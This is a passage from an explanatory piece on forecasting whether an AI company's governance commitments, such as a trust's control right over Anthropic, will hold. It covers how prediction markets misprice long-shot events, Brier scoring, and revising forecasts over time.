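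If a market on the trust did open, its price would need care. Suppose everyone believed the chance of a loss was 6%, but the contract traded at 10 cents. A trader could bet against it by paying 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the trust keeps its right. Her expected return would be

0.94 ÷ 0.90 = 1.044, or about 2.2% a year over two years.

If a safe bond pays 4%, a trader is better off buying the bond than betting against an unlikely event that is years away, so nobody corrects the price. Prediction markets therefore tend to overstate the chance of such events. They are more useful for short deadlines, such as the one for auditors.

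Most of the available expert opinions don't include a probability. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. This is consistent with a 94% chance that the trust keeps its right for two years. Fried's remark about OpenAI is harder to convert to a probability, because "it wouldn't surprise me" could mean 20% or 50%, and it applied only if the listing ran into trouble. A forecaster who talks to such experts should ask them for a probability and a date.

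### Scoring the forecasts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard score for probability forecasts in 1950. For each question, the forecaster subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability she gave, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that at the end of 2028 both control rights are intact and Anthropic has weakened its policy. The forecasts of 94%, 90% and 70% then score

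(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.30²) ÷ 3 = 0.035.

If the Foundation had lost its sole power, the middle term would be 0.90² and the average would be 0.30, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to every question. With only three questions, one surprise can give a sensible forecaster a score that bad.

The forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes the chance is p but states q, her expected score on that question is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 90% but states 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.10 instead of 0.09. The difference is small, but it adds up over many questions, and she scores a full point the one time in ten that she is wrong.

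Three questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is good. Suppose two people forecast events that each have a 6% chance of happening, and one always says 6% while the other always says 12%. The first person's expected score is better by only 0.0036 per question, but chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.03 per question. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 250 resolved questions. This is a strong reason to write many small questions with near dates, like the six on auditors, although questions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

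Scoring too early also introduces a bias. If the trust loses its majority in 2027, the question resolves that day, but if the trust keeps its majority, the question stays open until the end of 2028. A forecaster who checks her score halfway through will see mostly broken promises and conclude that she was too optimistic. She should score each group of questions only after the last deadline in the group has passed.

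She should also lower her estimate of a break as time passes without one. If the trust is still intact after a year, her 6% forecast for two years should fall to about 3% for the remaining year, unless something has made a change more likely. People often leave the old number unchanged, or raise it because a break seems overdue. She should record the date and reason for each revision and keep the original number, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were.
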